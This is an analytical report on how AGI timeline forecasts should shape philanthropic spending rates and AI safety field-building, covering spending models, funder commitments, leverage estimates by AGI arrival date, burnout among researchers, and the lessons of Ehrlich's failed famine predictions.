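If the chance of AGI is the same every year until it arrives, h is about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median wait in years. A five-year median gives an h of 13.9%, and a twenty-year median gives 3.5%. With d at zero and n at 1, a $1 billion fund would start by spending about $139 million a year under the five-year median and $35 million under the twenty-year median.

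Other values of n and r change the answer a good deal:

| Diminishing returns (n) | Return (r) | Share to spend, five-year median | Share to spend, twenty-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 22.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 7.7% | Nothing yet |
| 1 | Any | 13.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 16.9% | 11.7% |

The shorter timeline means faster spending in every row, but the choice of n can matter more than the timeline. With a 20% return, a funder who expects AGI in twenty years and sets n at 2 should spend faster than one who expects it in five years and sets n at 0.5.

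A constant yearly chance also fits most forecasts poorly, because they have long tails. When n is 1 and d is zero, the share to spend is one divided by the average number of years until AGI, whatever the forecast's shape. Kokotajlo's curve from January 2026 had a median about five years away and gave a 24% chance that AGI would not arrive by January 2037. If the chance of AGI after that is about 11% a year, the average wait is eight years and the fund should spend 12%. If it is only 3% a year, the average wait is 14 years and the fund should spend 7%. The median is the same in both cases, so a funder who uses only the median could spend nearly twice as much as the forecast justifies.

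### Patient donors and urgent ones

Trammell is best known for arguing that donors should wait. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* opens with the example of $1,000 invested at 5% a year, which would grow to about $17 million in 200 years. In his formula, when n is 1, a donor with a discount rate of 0.5% and no worry about AGI would spend only 0.5% a year, or $5 million from a $1 billion fund. Adding a median forecast of AGI in five years raises the spending rate to 14.4% a year.

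Tristan Cook has modelled how fast to spend money on AI safety. In *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*, he writes that he would almost certainly want donors to spend less now if he thought AGI would probably not arrive this century.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about how to divide work between early and late AI scenarios, thinks urgency alone doesn't determine whether donors should spend or save. In *Patient vs urgent longtermism* (2020), he considered donors who want to improve the long-run future, some by influencing the next few decades (the urgent group) and others by influencing much later ones. He tentatively advised both groups to spend rather than save, without giving a yearly rate, but he was slightly more in favour of saving by the urgent group.

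A donor who wants to influence the arrival of AGI may need cash during the few years when companies are building it. A patient donor can spend now on training people and developing ideas, and this work might grow in value faster than shares would. The simple model leaves out both possibilities because it assumes that nothing carries over from one year's work to the next.

### When early work adds up

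*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and divides each year's spending between research and influence over AI developers and governments. Research and influence build up over time, but both fade if the funder stops paying. Research loses about 3% of its value a year, and influence loses half in less than three years. Influence also gets more expensive as more people compete for it, so a dollar in 2022 bought about 60% as much influence as in 2015. As research and influence build up, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

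A computer then searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success. These are the average yearly shares for 2022 to 2030. They are given as ranges where different parts of the paper have slightly different figures.

| Median year for AGI | AI safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

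Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that the field actually spends no more than 3%.

When they wrote, 2030 was about eight years away. For a 2030 median, with their 2% discount rate and n equal to 1, the simple formula gives a spending rate of about 11%, less than half of what their model gives. Much of the difference probably arises because their model lets work accumulate. Research paid for in 2022 is mostly still useful whether AGI arrives in 2026 or 2030, so early spending helps in more of the possible futures.

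A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is close and slower spending if it is far away. A funder whose median forecast for AGI is 2030 has to spend heavily to reach the steep part of the curve at all, while one whose median is 2050 can let the money grow first.

The loss from spending at the wrong rate varies just as much. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raises the chance of success by about 39% in relative terms (from 20% to about 28%, for example) if the median date for AGI is 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty. If the median is 2050 and the problem is hard, the relative gain is under 2%.

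The model can also include a "fire alarm", after which everyone knows that AGI is about to arrive. Being able to spend 10% of the fund in the last six months improved the results by 36%, and being able to spend 20% in the last year improved them by 56%. Including the alarm also raised the best rate of spending before it, so the model doesn't support hoarding money for the alarm.

The model's exact percentages are unreliable. It has about 40 settings, and Cook wrote of his estimates, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." The model assumes that nobody else's research matters, which he and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, though campaigners for a pause hope to delay it. More than half of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted as the effective altruism movement's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried,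 whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. If donors had persuaded him to spend faster, more of that money would have been put to use, though bankruptcy courts can claw back recent gifts.

The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives a much lower best rate of spending, which never exceeds 5% a year even with an aggressive timeline. Its creator says the model is wrong. In both models, the best rate is higher when AGI is closer, but their rates differ by a factor of up to seven, so a funder who cites "the models" for a particular percentage is choosing between their assumptions.

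### Saving until AGI arrives

These calculations all assume that money is worth much less after AGI. The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson challenge this in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast about research they describe as early. They argue that large donors should wait to do most of their spending until an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and very quickly becomes far more capable.

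Part of MacAskill and Davidson's case is that AI investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times in value. The formula treats the return as independent of when AGI arrives, but AI shares would probably rise most if AGI were near, when the funder would also have the least time left. High returns alone don't justify waiting, since they drop out of the formula when n is 1. Their case also depends on money remaining useful once AGI arrives. They expect AI workers to end the shortage of skilled staff that limits charities today, and think a donor who adapts faster than large institutions would find extraordinary bargains.

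Carol N (2026) gives the most detailed reply in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for Manifund, an organisation that passes donors' money on to projects. According to Carol N, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of their budget by the end of 2029, while Manifund suggested 30% to 50%. If the giving is spread evenly from August 2026, MacAskill's figure works out at about 1.5% of the present fund a year, and Manifund's at about 9% to 15%.

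Carol N argues that other future donors also own AI shares. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If everyone's shares rise tenfold, that donor could later have $10 billion while others give $1 trillion a year, or about 1% of the total. Carol N also argues that organisations need time to find out what works and earn people's trust, and that humans may have little influence left by the time AI can run a foundation. A commenter quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues more bluntly that by then people will either have lost already or be winning with plenty of money around.

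MacAskill's position makes more sense for someone who expects humanity to survive but thinks some possible futures are far better than others. Carol N acknowledges that such a donor cares more about what happens during and after the intelligence explosion. MacAskill worries that the argument could fail if learning to give well takes years of real-world experience that AI can't shorten. He also favours spending now on whatever would help donors give more effectively later, so the dispute is mainly about when to spend the bulk of the money.

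A donor who plans to give later must also be able to sell their investments in time. Shares in a private company can make a donor rich on paper without providing money to pay researchers. In an online discussion of early investments in Anthropic, Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, appears to have conceded that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the proceeds "does not work too well" if timelines are very short.

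### What the large funders are doing

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Some of this money will pay for several years of work, so actual spending in 2026 will be lower than the amount committed. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three.

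The head of this grantmaking gives two main reasons for the increase. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and they say rapid progress, AI companies' revenue growth and their own use of AI have all shortened their forecast. The second is that new donors may soon bring far more money, and organisations have to grow before they can use it well. Coefficient Giving now has a team that plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of timelines.

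The effect of timelines is hard to separate from the effect of expected money, because Coefficient Giving has sped up its global health giving too. In July 2026 it raised that year's commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. That is nearly a sixfold increase, while AI safety commitments roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives expected future funding as the most important reason and AI as a secondary one. If AI goes well, it could make the world so much richer that fewer people need aid, so shorter timelines favour spending a fixed sum on global health sooner.

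The third reason is that Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funder, has long preferred to spend faster. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the foundation's available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford University's centre on philanthropy, Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna, said the couple were approaching "a spend-down rate", one that would eventually use up the fund. She did not give the rate or a final year.

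Fast giving has a practical limit, which the formula represents only crudely through n. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. To save time, it now usually requires approval from only one person besides the grant's investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Quick decisions help if AGI is near, but they leave less time to spot a bad plan, and a funder can't recover the time its grantees spend on one.

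The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has been much slower to spend. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.02% of what it held at the end of that year. It has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, or about 0.6%. In a discussion of *$1 billion is not enough*, one commenter defended keeping the shares by suggesting that many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. The shares would have to more than double in value every year to produce that return, and the grantees would still need useful ways to spend the money then.

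Donors who became rich from Anthropic have hardly begun to give. Before the company's November share offering, Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026) drew attention to the money coming from Anthropic and OpenAI. Others have since used her assumption that donors would give away about 10% of it a year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called that rate "not a crazy assumption" in a July 2026 conversation with the political theorist Rob Reich, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Reich pointed out that rich people have usually given only 1% or 1.5% a year.

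The simple formula can be solved for the timeline that would justify each rate, again with d at zero and n at 1.

| Rate | Share given each year | Median wait for AGI that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's pledge for 2026 | 0.6% | 116 years |
| Rich donors in the past, according to Reich | 1–1.5% | 46–69 years |
| Usual minimum for American private foundations | 5% | 14 years |
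| Assumption for the new AI fortunes | 10% | 7 years |

Nobody at the OpenAI Foundation expects AGI to be 116 years away. The foundation may be giving slowly because it is still setting up its grantmaking, and because its wealth consists of shares that it may not be able to sell quickly without losing money or control. But the gap between 116 years and the foundation's expectations for AGI is large enough to show that a funder's beliefs about AGI may have little to do with how fast it gives.

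Reich thinks donors who take AGI seriously ought to give much faster than earlier generations, because fewer causes would need charity in a world of abundance. He fears they will instead put the money in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich said that, despite this average, some donors leave their accounts untouched for a lifetime.

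Anthropic's founders have promised $112 billion. Spending 10% of that a year would come to about $11 billion in the first year, and spending 1.5% would come to about $1.7 billion. Most employees' shares are still locked up, so it is too early to tell which rate the new donors will spend at.

### When grantees supply the forecast

Some organisations that would benefit from faster spending also supply the evidence for it. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that people with short timelines had predicted AI progress much more accurately than he had. His evidence included an index of AI capabilities from Epoch. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Epoch is more than double its support for Epoch over the previous four years. Tuna said she came to feel the urgency partly by trusting the colleagues closest to the subject. Colleagues who work on AI get larger budgets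 when the funder thinks AI is urgent.

Under the formula, a grantee who persuaded a $1 billion fund to replace a twenty-year median with a five-year one would raise the fund's initial spending by about $104 million a year, and could receive some of that money. The fund would spend more each year than it otherwise would have for about 13 years, and less after that because it would have used up more of its money. An organisation with a two-year grant has little reason to worry about that later reduction.

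But grantees don't need an early AGI date to make this case. In the formula, a high d raises spending just as much as a high h. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal for riskier and faster funding, calls the discount rate on spending "extremely high" and cites closing political windows, including the approaching midterm elections. Carol N's argument that organisations need time to grow would favour early spending even under fairly long timelines. Carol N has an interest in the answer, since one suggested use for the money is $100 million for Manifund's own grantmaking programme.

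Slow spending benefits the companies that hold donor-advised funds because, as Reich notes, they earn fees on the money that stays in them. MacAskill's advice to wait appears to go against the interest of his employer, Forethought, which depends on donations. Forethought may lose little, though, because 5% of the new fortunes would still pay for many organisations of its size.

Forecasters who don't receive the money can still be wrong. Cotra worked for the funder when she built her 2020 model, whose median of about 2050 would justify spending only 2.3% a year. Berger also had no obvious reason to want short timelines. He spent most of his time at Coefficient Giving on global health and was at first sceptical of its AI work. He says that year after year he expected a slowdown that never came. His change of mind is better evidence than a grantee's forecast, though it rests partly on grantees'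 measurements.

A funder can check Epoch's measurements of what AI does now, because other researchers can rerun the benchmarks, but it must wait to see whether a prediction of AGI by 2030 comes true. A funder that relies on such a prediction should get it from people whose budgets don't depend on the answer. It could also ask applicants what they would do with the money if AGI were due in 2045. Coefficient Giving believes most of its AI work would be worth doing under long timelines. If so, a predicted date that is too early would lead it to fund much of that work too soon, but would waste less money than the change in its spending rate suggests.

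## What short timelines cost long-term field-building

Training researchers, founding institutes and recruiting students increase a field's future capacity, but they take years to produce results. If AGI arrives first, much of that effort will have achieved little, so it makes sense for people who expect AGI soon to choose faster work if their forecast is sound. But if someone exaggerated the forecast, they may give up long-term work that would have done more good.

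### Nineteen years from plan to research

An outreach programme goes through several stages before it produces research. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, added up the delays for a hypothetical local AI safety group. Its organisers spend two years developing good programmes, two years expanding them, and five years running the group at full size. Each member takes five years to become a capable researcher and then does five years of useful research. The last members finish that research 19 years after the group began.

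Some results come sooner. If members join steadily during the five years at full size, the earliest of them start useful research after nine years, and the group has done half its research after 14. For a group that began in January 2026, leaving out the few who joined while it was still growing, this gives:

| AGI arrives in January | Share of the group's research done by then |
|---|---|
| 2035 | None |
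| 2038 | 18% |
| 2040 | 50% |
| 2045 | All |

Leong's example assumes that members need five years of preparation, which may be too long. One reader had the impression that many leading safety researchers did good work almost immediately, or after about a year. If members needed only one year, the group would reach the halfway point in 2036 instead of 2040. That is still ten years after it began, because the organisers need time to build the group and people join gradually.

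Leong concluded that the most important time for movement-building comes well before the most important time for research, and might already have arrived. Thomas Woodside, who was running a competition for AI safety arguments, replied that if timelines were short, the best time had already passed. If AGI was five years away, he expected recruiting undergraduates "to not matter at all", though talking to policymakers or established researchers could still help. Another reader asked why people who worried about short timelines didn't move from community-building to research. Leong said he would favour that if he were more confident in short timelines. He also thought that most of humanity's chance of survival might depend on AGI coming later, when the new recruits would be ready.

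A group that began when Leong wrote would have reached full size in mid-2026, and its first full-size intake would be ready for research in 2031.

Student groups are an extreme case, but other work has the same problem. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) lists doctorates, books, new organisations, new research fields, foundational research and advancing in government. Some of these have benefits along the way. A doctoral student can publish papers before graduating, and a new institute can advise a government in its first year. But a book has almost no effect until people can read it, and foundational research may be of no use until somebody builds on it.

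The slowest projects can have the largest effects because they grow. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away part of their income, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. Most of the value of both projects came after their first three years.

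### Probability times leverage

How much effort to aim at a given AGI date depends on how likely that date is and on leverage, which is how much the effort would achieve if AGI arrived then. Suppose there is a 20% chance of AGI around 2028 and a 40% chance around 2036. If leverage is the same for both dates, 2036 should get twice as much effort. If leverage is three times as high for 2028, probability times leverage is 0.6 for 2028 and 0.4 for 2036, so 2028 should get one and a half times as much.

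Dividing a field's effort in exact proportion to these products is best only if doubling the effort aimed at a date halves the good done by the next bit of effort, but the rule is still a reasonable guide. One person usually can't divide their time so finely, and should look for the project with the highest total across all the dates.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks people working on AI safety have more leverage if timelines are short. If AGI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each one matters more. The danger is also greater, so there is more risk to reduce. Planning is easier too, because the companies, technical methods and political leaders involved are probably the ones we already know. Greenblatt adds that people tend to think more practically about the near future.

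The argument from danger is the weakest of these. Greater danger can increase the leverage of safety work, but if AGI is so close that no safety work can be ready in time, leverage is close to zero however great the danger is. Greenblatt's case holds only if short timelines are dangerous but still leave time to act.

Small changes in leverage can reverse a decision. The blog Multiplier gives the example of someone who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Greenblatt roughly estimates that 15% of the importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029, 45% between 2029 and the end of 2036, and the rest later. Someone who skips the degree would be working during the periods that hold the first 60% of the importance. Someone who takes it would miss the first 15% but be 1.4 times as effective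 during the next 45%, which is equivalent to 63%, so the degree comes out slightly ahead.

The blogger then triples the weight on the years before 2029, because of their higher leverage. Skipping the degree is now worth 90, and taking it is still worth 63. Raising the weight by only 20% would make the two options tie. The blogger adapted the tripling from a survey question about something slightly different and admits that it may be completely wrong. So whether this person should get a degree depends on a number that nobody knows to within 20%, and probably not to within a factor of two.

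### AGI in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is the most detailed attempt to compare leverage at different dates. It covers three futures, in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

MacAskill and Mia Taylor think that if advanced AI arrives in 2027, reaching out to students, building up AI safety research in China, and supporting candidates for junior political offices, who need years to reach more powerful ones, are all worth much less. They think detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques are worth more.

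They agree with Greenblatt that short timelines are more neglected and more dangerous, but they think people overlook the advantages of having more time. They report that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would have 2 to 6 times its 2027 resources by 2035, and about 6 to 56 times by 2045. It would also understand the problem better. But governments and other donors might be doing much of the work by then, which would reduce what one more person could add.

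Their main addition is to ask how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. The value of preventing a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future it saves. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth more if humanity would do well afterwards than if a dictator would probably seize power the following year.

To estimate how good that future would be, Mia Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all its expected value comes from the chance of an almost ideal outcome. They each then guessed the probability of meeting four conditions, assuming for each condition that the earlier ones had been met. Each cell gives Taylor's figure first, then MacAskill's.

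| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe, such as a pandemic or world war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflect and bargain well | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
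| All four together | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

The note gives Mia Taylor's total for 2045 as 14%, but her four guesses multiply to 16%. MacAskill's come to 4.2%, not the 4.3% he gives. Neither correction changes the order of the dates.

Of the AGI arrival dates they consider, MacAskill and Mia Taylor both rate 2035 highest. The future is worth about 30% more than in the 2027 case by Taylor's figures, and about 54% more by MacAskill's. Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AGI came in 2035 would therefore have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve this larger reduction. They doubt that donors would, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years, and they advise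 donors to focus on dates closer to 2035.

They give different advice to people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups. That work matters only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, and they think it is more likely to do so if timelines are long. They tentatively suggest that these people plan for dates like 2045.

The two authors have little confidence in the figures. They describe several as "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have rated 2027 highest on a different day. MacAskill's estimate of the chance that people in power will have good values is less than a third of Mia Taylor's for every date. Much of 2045's lower rating comes from their belief that China would by then be about as likely as the United States to lead in AI, and that extreme concentration of power is much more likely under Chinese leadership. A reader who disagrees about China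 could reasonably put 2045 above 2027.

The table leaves out the probability of each date by design, and adding it can easily outweigh everything else in the table. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of AGI around 2027 and a 40% chance of it around 2035. The earlier date would deserve more of their effort only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by more than about five or six times as much if AGI came in 2027 as they could if it came in 2035. An exaggerated forecast skews this comparison by raising the probability of the earlier date.

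### Ord's case for spreading the work

Ord thinks it is a mistake to argue over whether timelines are short or long. Well-informed people disagree, and most are very unsure themselves, so he recommends "broad timelines" that take a wide range of dates seriously. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median date for it is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

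He applied this to whether he should write another book. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, he had thought there wasn't time for another. A book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect, and he sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. The book would therefore keep 80% of the value it would have if it were certain not to come too late.

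That 80% makes the book look slightly better than it is, because a quick project would also help if AI came early. If both did equal good in the later futures, the quick project would be worth 1 and the book 0.8, so the book would have to do 25% more good to justify the wait. If effort in the early futures had three times the leverage, the quick project would be worth 1.4, and the book would have to do 75% more good. Ord acknowledges that the neglect of AI safety today can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. But he also thinks a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so the book could still be the better choice even if it had to do 75% more good.

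He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, accounting for AI timelines would make a quicker option better about half the time, even with a median of 2038.

Ord also argues that the world of 2035 may differ so much from today's that plans designed for today won't work. Different companies could lead the industry, China could have overtaken the West in chipmaking, and widespread unemployment could have changed what voters will accept. He concludes that people who take later dates seriously should be less keen on approaches tailored to present conditions and more open to ones that wouldn't work yet.

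He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early transformative AI. People who already work on AI safety may be doing too much, he thinks, though he admits that nobody can see all of their work. One reader disagreed, writing that many researchers study problems such as how to govern a world with advanced AI, but almost none of them ask how to solve those problems in time if AI came early.

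### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Besides making arguments about leverage, he gave earlier dates than Ord did. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If that automation made a book useless, the book would keep only half its expected value, so it would have to do twice as much good as a quick project to be equally worthwhile.

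He also argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes later, whereas work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AGI comes soon. A method for monitoring today's AI systems might still help in 2035, and the people who developed it would have ten more years of experience. But if AGI comes in 2029, a student group that won't produce researchers until 2035 will be too late to help.

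This works well for technical research but less well for field-building, because a project that relies on existing researchers doesn't make up for a failure to train new ones. MacAskill and Mia Taylor accept that research for short timelines can build a community that later turns to other problems, but point out that some long-term work has to begin now to be ready in time. If everybody followed Greenblatt's advice for ten years, the field would have better methods but too few people to apply them. He addressed it to most people rather than everyone, so he and Ord disagree mainly about how many should be exceptions.

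Greenblatt himself raised the counterargument he found most persuasive, which is that more people should plan for longer timelines if a large share of the work should go towards making the future better, rather than preventing takeover, and if that work has more leverage when timelines are long. MacAskill and Mia Taylor tentatively believe the second claim. Greenblatt believed neither, though he was very unsure.

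### Degrees, programmes and burnout

Some people have given up long-term plans because they expect AGI soon. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky* describes Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and doesn't plan to return. In an online discussion, *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, one person strongly discouraged almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out of college without an excellent alternative. They also suspected that a degree may become a more important signal to employers as AI improves, because work tests will reveal less about applicants. There seems to be no count of how many students have left college for this reason.

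Programmes have closed too, though timelines were rarely the main reason. The Atlas Fellowship (2023) gave high-school students $10,000 scholarships and an 11-day summer programme that covered AI, among other subjects. Open Philanthropy had awarded it $8.8 million in three grants. Its co-founder gave three reasons for closing it: funders were no longer likely to pay for the expansion he wanted, the programme had achieved less than he hoped, and rapid progress in AI had persuaded him and other staff that they could do more good by working on AI safety directly. A belief in short timelines may have contributed to the third reason, but the first two might have been enough on their own.

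Arkose, which introduced machine-learning professionals to AI safety, closed for lack of money. It had held one-to-one calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% of them said the first call had sped up their involvement. Experienced people can contribute much sooner than students, so funders who expect short timelines should favour this kind of field-building.

Funders are still putting serious money into new AI safety organisations and training programmes, according to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an August 2026 essay by someone who spent that summer at an office shared by many of the field's organisations. One projection puts the number of research fellowship places offered in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. Many of these fellowships last only a few months, which suits people who expect AGI soon.

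Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of how AI safety money is split between work suited to early AGI and work suited to later AGI. The Multiplier blogger suspects the split is already about right for someone who puts 44% of the weight on dates before 2029, while Ord worries that it leans too far towards early dates. The dates people expect do seem to affect what they want to fund. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field, run by the organisers of a meeting for them, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing AI takeover, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

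Short timelines could also contribute to burnout, and people who burn out may leave before they have made much use of their training. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, reports a survey of about 80 people who work on AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. The survey found that 68% had trouble switching off from work, 59% had experienced burnout, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Therapists told Rodriguez, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, that some of their patients live in a constant "low-grade emergency state" and feel unable to slow down.

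The survey can't show that short timelines are responsible. Some respondents work on factory farming, where AGI sets no deadline, and people under strain may have been more likely to answer. Other demanding careers have similar problems. In the journal Nature's international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Young people in AI safety share several of the postdocs' difficulties, including temporary contracts and fierce competition for permanent jobs.

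People in the field explain the strain in different ways. A programme manager quoted in the August essay blames the moral stakes, which make it hard to justify stopping work. Those stakes would be just as high if AGI were due in 2050. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* attributes the strain more to a lack of hope than to overwork. Short timelines could directly cause that lack of hope by convincing people that their work won't be ready in time.

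The essay also describes some senior people as excellent in a crisis but careless about ordinary management. They gave junior colleagues unclear instructions and forgot tasks that weren't urgent. A junior researcher who spends a week working out what a manager wants loses that week regardless of when AGI arrives. An experienced recruit from a well-run company may decide not to stay.

### Which losses come from exaggeration

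A person who drops a five-year project because of an honest forecast may regret it if AGI comes late, but the decision wasn't necessarily a mistake. Exaggeration causes a loss only when it changes the decision. The table illustrates this with a book that would be useless if AI came within five years, using Ord's chance of one in five and Greenblatt's of one in two. It gives the book's expected value when the best quick project is worth 1 and leverage is the same at every date.

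| Good done by the book if AI comes late | 20% chance of early AI | 50% chance of early AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.96: choose the quick project | 0.6: choose the quick project |
| 1.5 | 1.2: write the book | 0.75: choose the quick project |
| 3 | 2.4: write the book | 1.5: write the book |

Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that AI comes soon, but an organisation persuades writers that the chance is 50%. A writer whose book would be worth 1.2 should drop it at either probability, and one whose book would be worth 3 should write it at either. Only the middle writer makes a mistake, giving up a book with an expected value of 1.2 for an alternative worth 1. If the evidence does support 50%, that writer is right to drop the book, even though the book would have been the better choice if AI came late.

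Experts can also understate the probability. If the evidence supports 50% and a reassuring expert says 20%, the middle writer spends years on a book worth 0.75 instead of a quick project worth 1. With these figures, the loss is slightly larger than the loss from exaggeration.

To blame exaggeration for lost field-building, a critic would therefore have to find projects in the middle group and show that the people who dropped them relied on a forecast earlier than the evidence supported. Blair's departure from university doesn't settle this, because the degree's value to her and the forecast she relied on both matter. The closure of Atlas doesn't settle it either, since its founder was disappointed with its results.

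People can also come to believe in too early a date even if nobody has published one. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers mostly did not expect AGI within five years, but wrongly believed that their colleagues did. A student who asked them what the field thought would have heard an earlier date than most of them privately held. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, including treating forecasts of when AI could do something as forecasts of when it will. Someone who drops a doctorate after misreading a forecast this way has overestimated the urgency, even if the forecaster was careful.

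## What failed deadlines did to population and climate campaigns

If a predicted date passes and nothing happens, people may not believe the forecaster's next warning. Two older movements have faced this problem. In the late 1960s, campaigners against population growth predicted mass starvation within about a decade, and climate campaigners have since set several deadlines for the world to act.

### Famine in the 1970s

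Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford University biologist, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968 with his wife, Anne. It opens with the claim that "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" (Kovarik, *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, 2026). Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (Legal Planet, *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*, 2020). He did not give a probability for this prediction.

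Famines killed people in the 1970s, but far fewer than predicted. Kovarik mostly credits the Green Revolution, in which governments and research institutes supplied poor countries with high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery. Norman Borlaug, one of its leaders, won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize. In his Nobel lecture, he agreed with Ehrlich that the larger harvests were only a reprieve and that population growth still had to slow.

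Ehrlich also said that if he were a gambler, he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Even money means a 50% chance, which was absurdly high but still gave England an equal chance of surviving. People who repeat the prediction often leave out the odds, as Kovarik does. In 2015 the New York Times columnist Clyde Haberman joked that England was "still with us" and so was India.

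### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the metals cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five fell in real terms. Together they lost about 58% of their value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

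Simon was lucky in the decade the bet covered. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) replayed the bet over all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61% of them. The periods overlap, so they provide much less evidence than 98 separate bets would. Metal prices are also a poor test of a prediction about hunger. Ehrlich later offered to bet on 15 other trends, including temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon declined, and would have lost 11 of the 15 bets.

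Even so, the bet damaged Ehrlich's side of the argument. A bet with a date and a cheque is much easier to remember than a long argument about which prices to measure. Kiel and colleagues note that most environmental economics textbooks describe the bet, and that some people treat it as proof that resource scarcity isn't an important problem.

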